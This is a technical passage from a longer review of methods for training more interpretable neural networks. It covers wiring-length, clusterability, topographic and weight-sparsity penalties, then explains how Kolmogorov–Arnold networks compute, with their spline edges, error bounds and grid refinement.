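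Nainani also claims that BIMT makes circuits faster to find, because a sparse network narrows the search. The search took 93.8 seconds with BIMT and 95.4 with no penalty for circles, and 84.5 and 86.5 seconds for lines. These differences of about 2% are barely a speed-up, and the search method tries every neuron even in a sparse network. Training, however, took much longer with swaps and needed almost 1.5 times as much memory as the other methods. Nainani also worries that if a network can use only a few neurons, each might serve several unrelated functions, which would make a small circuit harder to understand. His experiment does not settle whether this happens.

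### Position and function in recurrent networks

The reshuffling test in *Growing Brains* showed that BIMT puts neurons that are active in the same tasks close together. For that test, Liu and colleagues arranged the 400 hidden neurons of a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, on a 20 × 20 grid. The 20 tasks, modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys, share subtasks, so a network can handle them more efficiently by reusing groups of neurons.

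Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied in each task and clustered neurons with similar profiles into functional groups. About 100 of the 400 neurons mattered, and most of these were in the middle of the grid. Their groups formed visible patches. Liu and colleagues measured compactness in two ways, one of which was the share of isolated neurons, those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours. Connections generally weakened with distance, but there was a second peak of fairly strong ones at about 0.6 on a grid one unit wide. Liu and colleagues think these probably link different modules.

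The original 20 tasks are a weak test because a network can solve them with neurons that connect only to themselves, and such a connection has no length to penalise. Liu and colleagues therefore tried 84 harder tasks that require connections between neurons, and again found spatial groups. BIMT balanced accuracy and sparsity better than L1 on the original tasks with the neurons in a grid, but only about as well as L1 on the 84 tasks or with the neurons in a line.

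Liu and colleagues showed that neighbouring neurons are active in the same tasks. They did not remove groups of neurons to see which tasks would fail, so they did not show that each group does a separable job.

Grouping single neurons can also miss part of the organisation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks of the same kind. With the softplus activation function, the modules were visible in individual neurons. With tanh, most neurons contributed similarly to both tasks being compared, and only 30% were specialised, but separate modules appeared in patterns of activity across many neurons. A map that gives each neuron one place and one colour cannot show such modules.

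### Extensions since 2025

No one appears to have independently rerun the formula and permutation experiments, but researchers have extended the idea. The most thorough extension is *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025). They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train small MLPs to move through grid worlds. The networks had to reach a goal in two or three dimensions while avoiding moving obstacles, or find the correct one of two keys.

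Soligo and colleagues kept the length penalty and the swaps but made the penalty logarithmic, so that it pushes small weights toward zero more strongly. After most of the training, they removed the weakest weights and neurons, then trained the rest without the penalty, which recovered some performance. The networks developed separate modules for movement along different axes. An algorithm identified these modules from the strength of the connections and the correlations between neurons' activations, so they didn't have to be found by inspecting a drawing of the network.

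To test what each module did, the researchers disabled it by setting all its weights to −50. Disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one three-dimensional network, and disabling another cut up and down moves by 95% in a key-finding network. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module lowered the success rate but did not raise the share of actions that ended in failure, so the other modules kept working. The modules were less cleanly separated under a weaker penalty, where disabling the one for left and right reduced those moves by only 42%.

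At the point where modules emerged, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer, and the final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters.

The same training also exposed a weakness in a network that played the video game Pong. Its drawing showed strong connections from the opponent's position. Because the opponent always followed the ball, the network had learned to rely on the opponent's position and would be vulnerable to an opponent that played differently. Other researchers had already found this flaw by another method. The drawing led Soligo and colleagues to remove the opponent's position from the inputs and retrain the network, with only a small loss of performance. The network was so simple that it had only one module.

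Networks can develop functional specialisation without a wiring-length penalty. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained MLPs on five related arithmetic rules with an L1 penalty that did not depend on distance. They silenced each weight in turn to see which rules it affected, then kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule. The resulting subnetworks largely preserved performance on that rule and did worse on the others. In the deepest hidden layer, a score for how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular rules rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a fairly strong one.

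Distance may still affect how well the wiring matches the function. When Soligo and colleagues removed the distance term from their penalty, the modules found from connections agreed less with those found from activations. Swaps helped isolate the modules but did not improve this agreement. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), which let networks learn the positions of their neurons, found that modularity rose steadily with the strength of a distance-based penalty, while in the other networks it peaked at weaker penalties. Plain L1 had the stronger effect on clustering, the tendency of a neuron's neighbours to connect to each other.

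Neuroscientists are pursuing the same idea for reasons other than readability. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* reports that networks trained with a wiring cost can reproduce the distribution of connection lengths in the nervous systems of a roundworm and a sea squirt. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), recurrent networks built from data on mouse visual cortex learned three decision tasks better when their neurons had realistic positions. Starting from weights based on the mouse neurons' recorded activity helped more.

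## Penalties for modules and spatial order in larger networks

Besides BIMT, researchers have tried several other penalties meant to give a network a visible structure, some of them in language models with up to a billion parameters. These penalize different things, and some do not depend on distance.

### Distance and communication

Neuroscientists introduced spatially embedded recurrent neural networks (seRNNs) in 2023, the same year as BIMT. Every neuron has a fixed position, and the penalty multiplies each weight by the length of its connection, as in BIMT. It then multiplies the result by a third number, the communicability of the two neurons:

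$$\ell = \ell_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\,d_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons i and j, and $c_{ij}$ measures how easily a signal can get from one to the other by any route. To compute it, one takes the matrix of absolute weights and divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two neurons' total connection strengths. With A for the resulting matrix,

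$$C = e^{A} = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots$$

The matrix A contains the direct connections, A² the routes of two steps, and A³ the routes of three. The shrinking fractions make longer routes count less. A connection therefore receives a larger penalty when other routes also link its two neurons. BIMT penalizes a redundant connection as much as an essential one of the same length and weight.

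The first seRNNs had 100 recurrent neurons and learned a simple inference task. They developed modules and a "small-world" layout, in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep any two neurons within a few steps of each other. Neurons with similar functions ended up close together. According to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, the networks still performed their task well.

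Individual neurons in these spatially ordered networks were still hard to label because they were mixed-selective, meaning that each responded to a combination of task variables. This is close to polysemanticity.

The follow-up paper *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, 2024) found that spatial networks settle into a much narrower range of wiring patterns than baseline models do. The paper calls their connectivity "readily interpretable" given the known constraints, which is a claim about the wiring. Someone who knows the penalty can explain why a connection exists or is short, but may still not know what it computes.

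Later work has mostly moved closer to neuroscience. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes spatial networks that predicted human brain activity in scans not used to build them, but only when the model's regions had their true positions. The networks acquired their geometry early in training, then partly lost it as they learned the task. BIMT's higher errors on some formulas suggest a similar conflict between spatial order and performance.

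### Clusters without geometry

Networks can form modules without their neurons being assigned positions. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured how well a network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Trained networks were often more clusterable than randomly initialised ones. Adding a penalty for poor clusterability made MLPs more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy.

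Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, simplified the idea. They split the neurons on both sides of a layer into k clusters, paired the clusters, and rewarded weights that stay within a pair. A larger study, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, uses this measure:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same cluster}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}, \qquad \ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} - \lambda\,C$$

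C is 0.25 if all the weights in a layer have the same size and there are four equal clusters, and it is 1 if no connection crosses between clusters. The 2024 version used the weights themselves instead of their squares, so positive and negative weights could cancel each other out.

Unlike BIMT's penalty, this one does not use distances, and it does not push the weights inside a cluster towards zero, because C is a ratio and halving every weight leaves it unchanged. A cluster can therefore stay as densely connected as an ordinary layer. The clusters are also chosen before training. Golechha and colleagues tried starting from clusters that an algorithm found in the network, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. This can work because the reordering symmetry makes one set of neurons as good as another before training.

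The researchers found hardly any clusters without the penalty. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best two-way split gave C = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding, but the measures differ, and a network can be more clusterable than a random one while its clusters remain badly entangled.

With the penalty, C rose quickly. In Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, two epochs of fine-tuning raised it from 0.24 to 0.97 for four clusters. The clusters are still not cleanly separated, because three quarters of the weights in such a layer cross between clusters, and many small weights can carry a signal. At C = 0.97, a typical crossing weight is about a ninth the size of a typical weight inside a cluster.

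The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues used automated pruning to find the part of a network that recognises each CIFAR-10 class. Without the penalty, these circuits had 61% more parameters on average (range 33% to 90%). On MNIST they had 8% to 68% more. Some of this difference follows almost automatically, because the penalty removes most of the connections in one layer before the pruning starts. A comparison with plain L1 would have shown how much the clusters contribute, but the 2024 paper does not include one. On accuracy, it reports only that the clustered networks performed similarly to the originals.

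#### Do the clusters specialise?

The 2024 paper also claimed that the clusters specialise. To test this, the researchers switched off either one cluster at a time or all but one, and measured accuracy for each class. One cluster could recognise trucks almost on its own, and accuracy on trucks collapsed without it. Another contributed much of the network's ability to recognise ships.

The 2025 study ran the same test on networks trained without the penalty and found that their clusters specialise too. The penalty had therefore not caused the specialisation, and the later paper drops the claim. Passing a removal test is good evidence for a method only if clusters in ordinary networks do not pass it as well. Golechha withdrew the 2024 preprint in July 2025 because its content and author list had changed enough to need a new submission.

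In language models, Golechha and colleagues clustered only the matrices that lead into and out of the MLPs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-1B on chemistry problems. In Gemma, the clusters hardly specialised in categories of problems, with or without the penalty, and the model trained without it performed better in these tests. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually could not handle a sample on its own, whether or not the model was trained with the penalty.

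An earlier version of the 2025 paper drew a more favourable conclusion for language models. No single cluster was enough for about 30% of samples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. But for many samples in the modular model, any one of three clusters was enough by itself, which looks more like redundancy than a division of labour. The penalty controls where the large weights go but does not push the clusters to do different jobs.

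The best result for readability came from a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. It solved the task with every component fully divided into clusters. Its embeddings had nearly the same frequency pattern as those of ordinary networks, so it seems to have learned the same algorithm in a form that is easier to search.

### Maps in language models

Topographic penalties place neurons on a map and push neighbours to respond alike. The idea again comes from the brain, where nearby neurons often respond to similar things. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) applied such a penalty to a 12-layer language model similar in design and size to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

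They arranged the 784 outputs of every attention layer and MLP on a grid of 28 by 28. For each pair of units, they computed the correlation between the two activations over a batch of text, and the inverse of the distance between the two positions. The penalty for layer k compares these two lists, $r_k$ and $d_k$:

$$SL_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \operatorname{corr}(r_k, d_k)\bigr)$$

The penalty is 0 when the correlation between units is highest for neighbours and decreases along with inverse distance, and ½ when position and activity are unrelated. Training adds 2.5 times each layer's penalty to the usual next-token prediction loss. A grid of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, so Rathi and colleagues used only five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer at each step, each with at most 121 units.

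TopoLM's penalty is calculated from the activity of units, not from their weights. Rathi and colleagues treat similar activity among neighbouring units as an easily computed substitute for short wiring. The model keeps all its connections, so someone tracing a computation through it would have just as many to follow, although the units are more neatly arranged.

The aims of neuroscience and readability can differ. When the units had the same positions in every layer, training lowered the penalty by making the model pass the same spatial pattern from layer to layer. The researchers scrambled the positions separately for each layer to prevent this, because brains are not built as such a stack of layers. A person following a feature through the network might well have preferred the unscrambled version.

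The spatial penalty made TopoLM somewhat less accurate. After training on text from a pool of 10 billion tokens, its validation loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for a control with the same settings and no spatial penalty. Its perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, was 21.6, compared with 19.4 for the control. TopoLM also scored slightly lower on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, but matched the control on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A stronger penalty hurt performance, and a weaker one produced too little spatial order.

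Rathi and colleagues gave the model 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words, the same materials that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. Units that responded more to sentences formed clusters, and these clusters responded similarly to other kinds of text. Other clusters responded more to verbs or to nouns, but this clustering was moderate for individual units and became strong only after the researchers blurred the model's map of units to imitate a brain scanner. Blurring is reasonable for a comparison with scans, but someone inspecting the model itself would see only moderate clustering of verbs and nouns.

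Other researchers have made maps in different ways. *Topoformer* (2025), which BinHuraib and colleagues first presented in 2024, restricts connections inside the attention layers to nearby units. It produced maps in a version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, without a significant loss of performance. *TopoNets* (2025) uses a penalty on weights that pushes each layer to resemble a blurred copy of itself. The paper applies the penalty to image classifiers, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and vision transformers, and to the language models NanoGPT and GPT-Neo-125M. On images, the networks performed substantially better than earlier topographic models with a similar degree of spatial order, but this comparison does not measure any loss of performance relative to an ordinary network.

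As for readability, the maps have so far shown where a model responds to something, but not how it computes anything. A patch of units that responds most strongly to verbs is a useful place to start, but a researcher would still have to trace what feeds the patch and show that disabling it impairs the handling of verbs in particular. The main evidence for TopoLM is that its maps resemble those in the brain, and *Topoformer* presents interpretability mainly as a possible future benefit of spatial order.

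### Few connections and no map

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite approach. Each neuron has very few connections but no position or assigned cluster. After every training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until only about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. Unlike an L1 penalty, this limit does not push the remaining weights toward zero.

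The models learned from Python code. To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they replaced as many parts of the network as they could with those parts' average activations while still reaching a fixed loss. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models comes from this search. Removing a task's circuit from the full network severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

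The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which quotation mark closes it. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine, so a researcher might have found this circuit without knowing the task.

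Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give a lower average (0.05) than one among 10 (0.1). Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. None of the topographic maps has yet allowed someone to predict an unexpected error from reading the network and then find it.

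Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting some further parts, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. In harder tasks, many neurons still took part in several unrelated computations.

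This method needs much more compute than any of the spatial penalties. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better software could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out the method for frontier models. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits. Gao and colleagues hope to train sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to look in them for patterns that also occur in larger models.

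The researchers also tested the bridges that connect a sparse model to a dense one. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used dense models with four layers.

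A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single weights have meanings. It examines Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as another dense control. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed two tests of interpretability, a far larger share than in the dense models. The paper also reports that a large share of all parameters is interpretable, but this figure includes the zeros, which are trivial to interpret. The figure for nonzero weights is more informative, because in a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, the total would be high even if none of the nonzero weights were interpretable.

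### The largest tests so far

The table compares the largest language models to which researchers have applied each penalty, as far as these works go.

| Method | What training favours | Largest language model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seRNNs | Short connections, few redundant routes | None | Task performance stayed strong in small recurrent networks |
| Clusterability (Golechha and colleagues) | Large weights inside preset clusters | Gemma-1B, fine-tuned | Ordinary model did better on chemistry |
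| TopoLM (Rathi and colleagues) | Similar activity in neighbours | About the size of GPT-2 small, trained from scratch | Validation loss of 3.075 instead of 2.966 |
| *TopoNets* | Similar weights in neighbours | GPT-Neo-125M | Better on images than earlier topographic models |
| Weight sparsity (Gao and colleagues) | Very few nonzero weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

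The penalties that were easiest to scale have helped least in explaining networks. A clusterability loss can be added when fine-tuning a billion-parameter model, but the resulting clusters do not clearly do separate jobs. Weight sparsity has produced the most convincing explanations, but it is too inefficient for the models people use. Network size alone is therefore a poor measure of progress with these methods.

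None of these language-model experiments used BIMT itself. Liu and colleagues left the question open in 2023, and a summary of their paper by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, also lists it as open.

A rough count suggests that the arithmetic for BIMT's swaps need not be an obstacle in larger networks, although Golechha and colleagues say the swaps take a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP. With Liu and colleagues' setting of six high-scoring neurons per layer, a round of swaps would compare about 18,000 pairs in each of 12 layers. The whole round would take about as much arithmetic as training on a few tokens, and a training step normally covers thousands. Layer normalisation and residual connections are probably harder problems, and they already complicated BIMT in Liu and colleagues' small transformer. A deep language model may not train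 well without layer normalisation, and reordering the list that all the layers share may shorten the wiring in one layer but lengthen it in another.

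## How a Kolmogorov–Arnold network computes

The penalties described so far change the weights an ordinary network learns, whereas a KAN replaces the weights with learned curves. The idea comes from a 1957 theorem about functions of several variables, although today's KANs depart from it in important ways.

### The theorem and the dispute about it

In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built from functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted this, and in 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved something stronger: functions of one variable are enough, as long as one can also add. For any continuous function f of n inputs between 0 and 1,

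$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} g_j\bigl(h_{j,1}(x_1) + \dots + h_{j,n}(x_n)\bigr)$$

Each inner function h transforms a single input. Each outer function g transforms one of the 2n+1 sums, and adding the results gives f. With two inputs, this takes ten inner and five outer functions, however complicated f is. The inner functions can be the same for every f.

*The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) explains this with a simple construction. For the inputs 0.25 and 0.71, one function puts a zero after each decimal digit of the first to give 0.2050, and another puts a zero before each decimal digit of the second to give 0.0701. Their sum, 0.2751, contains the digits of both inputs, so a single outer function can recover the inputs and return f(0.25, 0.71).

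This version is simpler than Kolmogorov's because its functions can jump. When the first input reaches 0.5 from below, its spread-out version jumps from about 0.409 to 0.5. Kolmogorov's functions are continuous, which makes the proof much harder, but they are still extremely rough.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that the theorem could help explain neural networks with several layers. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, replied that the theorem was irrelevant to neural networks. They had two objections, according to Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*. The inner functions are far from smooth (their graphs are fractals), unlike the functions in a neural network. The outer functions depend on f, so no formula with a fixed set of adjustable parameters covers them all.

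Kůrková answered both objections by approximating the function instead of representing it exactly. Kolmogorov built his inner functions in infinitely many rounds, each replacing the steps of a staircase with smaller steps. If the construction stops after finitely many rounds, sums of ordinary neurons can approximate the resulting functions as closely as one likes. The same kind of sum, with adjustable weights, can approximate the outer functions.

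This construction requires a large network. In *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks* (1992), Kůrková calculated that for n inputs it needs nm(m+1) neurons in the first hidden layer and m²(m+1)ⁿ in the second, where m is at least 2n+1 and grows with the accuracy required. With two inputs, that is at least 60 neurons in the first layer and 900 in the second. With ten inputs, the second layer needs more than 10¹⁶. Kůrková thought that better estimates might be possible for special types of function.

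Liu and colleagues accept that the theorem's functions may be impossible to learn in practice. They allow KANs to have any number of layers of any width, whereas the theorem has two layers and 2n+1 sums. They also assume that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and compositional, meaning that they combine a few simple steps, each involving few variables. They compare this to the attitude of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than about the worst case.

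Their example of why depth matters is

$$f = \exp\bigl(\sin(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2 + x_4^2)\bigr)$$

Three layers of smooth curves can compute this function by applying squares, then sines, then an exponential, but two such layers may not be enough. In an experiment with a similar function, a KAN with two layers and nine hidden nodes did much worse than one with three layers and four hidden nodes.

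The theorem inspired KANs but does not guarantee that they work, because it covers two layers of possibly fractal functions, while a KAN can have any number of layers of smooth functions. Liu and colleagues knew of no version of the theorem for deeper networks.

### A KAN layer

A KAN layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs has a separate edge function $\phi_{q,p}$ from every input p to every output q. Each output node adds up what arrives:

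$$x'_q = \sum_{p=1}^{n_{\text{in}}} \phi_{q,p}(x_p)$$

An MLP layer would have $w_{qp}x_p$ in place of $\phi_{q,p}(x_p)$, and would then apply the fixed function σ to the sum.

Each edge function has two parts:

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\text{silu}(x) + w_s \sum_i c_i B_i(x)$$

The first part is a weight times SiLU, the smooth relative of ReLU from the BIMT experiments. The second is a B-spline, a sum of fixed-shape bumps $B_i$ weighted by learned coefficients $c_i$. The bumps are defined on a grid that divides the input range into G equal intervals. With the usual cubic splines (k = 3), each bump spans four neighbouring intervals and consists of cubic polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Covering the whole range takes G + k bumps, so a grid of five intervals has eight coefficients to learn.

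At a grid point, only three bumps differ from zero, and the height of the spline is

$$\frac{c_{i-1} + 4c_i + c_{i+1}}{6}$$

If one coefficient is 6 and the others are 0, the spline has heights of 1, 4 and 1 at three neighbouring grid points and 0 at the rest. Changing a coefficient therefore reshapes only one part of the curve. In an MLP, changing a weight usually alters the output over a much wider range of inputs.

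Training starts with the coefficients close to zero, so each edge function begins as roughly a multiple of SiLU. Gradient descent then adjusts the coefficients together with $w_b$ and $w_s$. Deeper networks feed each layer's outputs into the next, as in an MLP.

Unlike an ordinary weight, a spline covers only a limited range of inputs, and the values at the hidden nodes can shift out of that range during training. Beyond the last bump the spline is zero, and only the SiLU part responds. Liu and colleagues therefore update the grids during training to match the values that arrive. They first tried normalising the values to keep the input range fixed, but this worked less well.

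### Multiplication by hand

KAN nodes can only add, so multiplication has to come from the curves. One way uses the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

A KAN of shape [2,2,1] can compute the product xy with six edge functions. The two edges into the first hidden node leave x and y unchanged, so the node holds u = x + y. The edges into the second hidden node leave x unchanged and flip the sign of y, which gives v = x − y. The two edges to the output compute u²/4 and −v²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, the hidden nodes hold 5 and 1, and the output is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6.

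Four of these curves are straight lines and two are parabolas. Cubic splines can reproduce both exactly, so the network can multiply without error even on a coarse grid, as long as the grid covers the inputs. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, u and v can range from −2 to 2, so the second layer's grids have to cover that interval. A ReLU network of any finite size can only approximate the product, because its output is piecewise linear.

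A network of the same shape can multiply x and y in other ways. The hidden nodes could hold u = x + y and v = x² + y², and the edges to the output could compute u²/2 and −v/2, which sum to xy. For positive inputs, a single hidden node is enough, since xy = exp(log x + log y). Several KANs trained on the same data might therefore learn quite different curves and all be correct.

### How accurate the curves can be

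Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about how fast the error can fall as the grid becomes finer. Suppose some KAN with smooth curves represents f exactly. Replacing each of those curves with the best spline on a grid of G intervals gives a network whose error is at most

$$C\,G^{-(k+1)}$$

where C does not depend on G. The proof uses the classical result for a single curve. It replaces the curves one layer at a time, shows that each replacement adds an error of this order, and sums the errors. With cubic splines the exponent is −4, so doubling G divides the bound by 16.

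In practice the error fell more slowly. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,1,1] KAN on exp(sin(πx) + y²), which a network of this shape can represent exactly. The typical error on test data fell roughly as G⁻³, so doubling G divided it by about 8. A few test points had much larger errors, probably because of effects at the edges of the input range. When they used the median squared error, which such points hardly affect, the rate came closer to G⁻⁴. The theorem describes the best possible splines, which training may not find.

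The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, so Liu and colleagues conclude that KANs can avoid the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in difficulty as inputs are added. A single spline over all n inputs would need about Gⁿ coefficients, or ten billion for ten inputs and G = 10. A KAN avoids this growth because it uses only curves of one variable, provided the network stays small.

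That conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is that a representation with smooth curves exists. For cubic splines, each curve needs four continuous derivatives, but Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees only that the curves are continuous. Even a familiar formula such as exp(log x + log y) fails this condition if x can reach zero, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity. The difference of squares satisfies it.

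The second condition concerns the constant C, which depends on f and on how the KAN represents it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that C therefore depends on the number of inputs, and leave the details to future work. For example, if a hundred curves feed one node, their errors can add up. If C grew quickly enough with the number of inputs, the curse of dimensionality would return.

KANs still suffer from the curse of dimensionality on functions that are smooth but have no known compositional structure. *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that very deep KANs can reach an error of order L⁻²ˢ⁄ᵈ, where L is the number of layers, s the number of derivatives and d the number of inputs. With four derivatives and ten inputs, doubling the depth divides this bound by only about 1.7. Very deep ReLU networks achieve the same rate, and both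 kinds of network need weights of unlimited precision to do so. The advantage in the original theorem comes from its assumption that f has a compositional structure.

### Refining the grid

To make an MLP more accurate, people usually train a larger one from scratch. With a KAN, one can keep the trained network and refine its curves, which Liu and colleagues call grid extension. For each edge, they choose the coefficients c′ of a spline on a finer grid so that it matches the old spline as closely as possible:

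$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl(\sum_j c'_j B'_j(x) - \sum_i c_i B_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Training then continues from almost the same function, with more coefficients to adjust.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a [2,5,1] KAN and 1,000 training samples of exp(sin(πx) + y²). They started with G = 3 and refined the grid every 200 steps until G = 1,000. The training error fell in steps, with a sharp drop after each refinement, except at the finest grid, where the optimiser stopped making progress.

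The error on test data fell and then rose. The network has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edges, so it has about 15G parameters. Liu and colleagues guessed that the best grid would give the network as many parameters as training samples, so G = 1,000/15 ≈ 67. The best value in the experiment was around 50. With finer grids, the curves can pass through the training samples while bending the wrong way between them.

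A [2,1,1] KAN reached a lower test error on the same task. It has only three edges, so by the same rule its limit should be near G = 333. Its error kept falling up to a larger G than before. However, Liu and colleagues knew the right shape because they knew the formula. Someone with real data would have to find the shape, for instance by pruning a larger network.

### The same layer as a matrix

With its grids held fixed, a KAN layer can be written in a more familiar form. The bumps don't change during training; only the numbers in front of them do. If all the edges leaving a node share a grid, one can compute the bumps once for each input and collect the numbers in a matrix W:

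$$x'_q = \sum_p \sum_{i=0}^{G+k} W_{q,pi}\,b_i(x_p)$$

Here $b_0$ is SiLU and the other $b_i$ are the bumps. The entries of W are $w_b$ for SiLU and $w_s c_i$ for the bumps. The layer first expands each input into G + k + 1 numbers by a fixed rule, then applies one linear map. With two inputs, five outputs, G = 5 and cubic splines (k = 3), it expands the inputs into 18 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix of 90 weights.

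A deep KAN therefore alternates fixed nonlinear functions with weighted sums, as an MLP does. Liu and colleagues themselves call KANs "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs", and Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, describe a KAN layer as a fully connected layer that applies its nonlinearity before the weighted sum. When Yu and colleagues gave MLPs learnable B-splines as activation functions, the MLPs matched or beat KANs at fitting formulas, which suggests that the benefit there comes from the splines and not from putting a separate one on every edge.

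So KANs are a new kind of network only in a limited sense. They differ from MLPs in how they group their weights. An MLP could also be drawn with curves on its connections, but every curve leaving a layer would be the same σ at a different scale, so the drawing would show little more than the size of the weights. In a KAN, the G + k + 1 weights on an edge together form one curve, which can have almost any shape and which a person can look at without knowing the individual weights. KANs also differ in their grid updates, which change the expansion to follow the data, and the matrix form holds only between these updates.

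Wang and colleagues showed that a KAN can reproduce any ReLU network exactly with the same width, at most twice as many layers and a grid of only two intervals. One KAN layer can compute the weighted sums with straight lines, and the next can apply ReLU with curves that bend at the middle grid point. These splines have k = 1, so they consist of straight pieces. Because ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function, KANs can too, and this argument does not need Kolmogorov's theorem.

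Converting a KAN to an MLP increases the width more than the reverse conversion does. Without the SiLU terms, a KAN of width W can be rewritten as an MLP of width (G + 2k + 1)W² with at most twice as many layers, whose activation function is ReLU raised to the power k. For W = 5, G = 10 and k = 3, each layer has 425 neurons. Wang and colleagues conclude that KANs with fine grids may represent some functions more efficiently than MLPs, but they do not know whether a smaller MLP would suffice for deep networks. Their construction allows each edge its own grid. If the edges leaving a node share a grid, as in the matrix form above, the width falls to (G + 2k + 1)W, which is 85 in this example.

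### Learning rapid variations

Two networks that can represent the same functions may still learn them differently. MLPs tend to learn the slow variations in a function before the rapid ones, a tendency called spectral bias. This often helps with noisy data, because noise varies rapidly, but it is a disadvantage when a scientist needs the rapid variations.

Wang and colleagues analysed a KAN with a single layer, which "is a linear model" because its output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, so fitting it by squared error is linear regression. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more gently in some directions than in others, so they compared the largest and smallest curvatures. Apart from a few directions, the ratio of largest to smallest is at most a constant times the number of inputs, no matter how fine the grid is. For an MLP with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, the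 ratio grows like n⁴, so doubling the width makes it 16 times larger.

The excluded directions affect how to read a KAN's curves. Raising one curve by 1 and lowering another curve into the same node by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so a curve's height on the plot carries no information, though its shape can.

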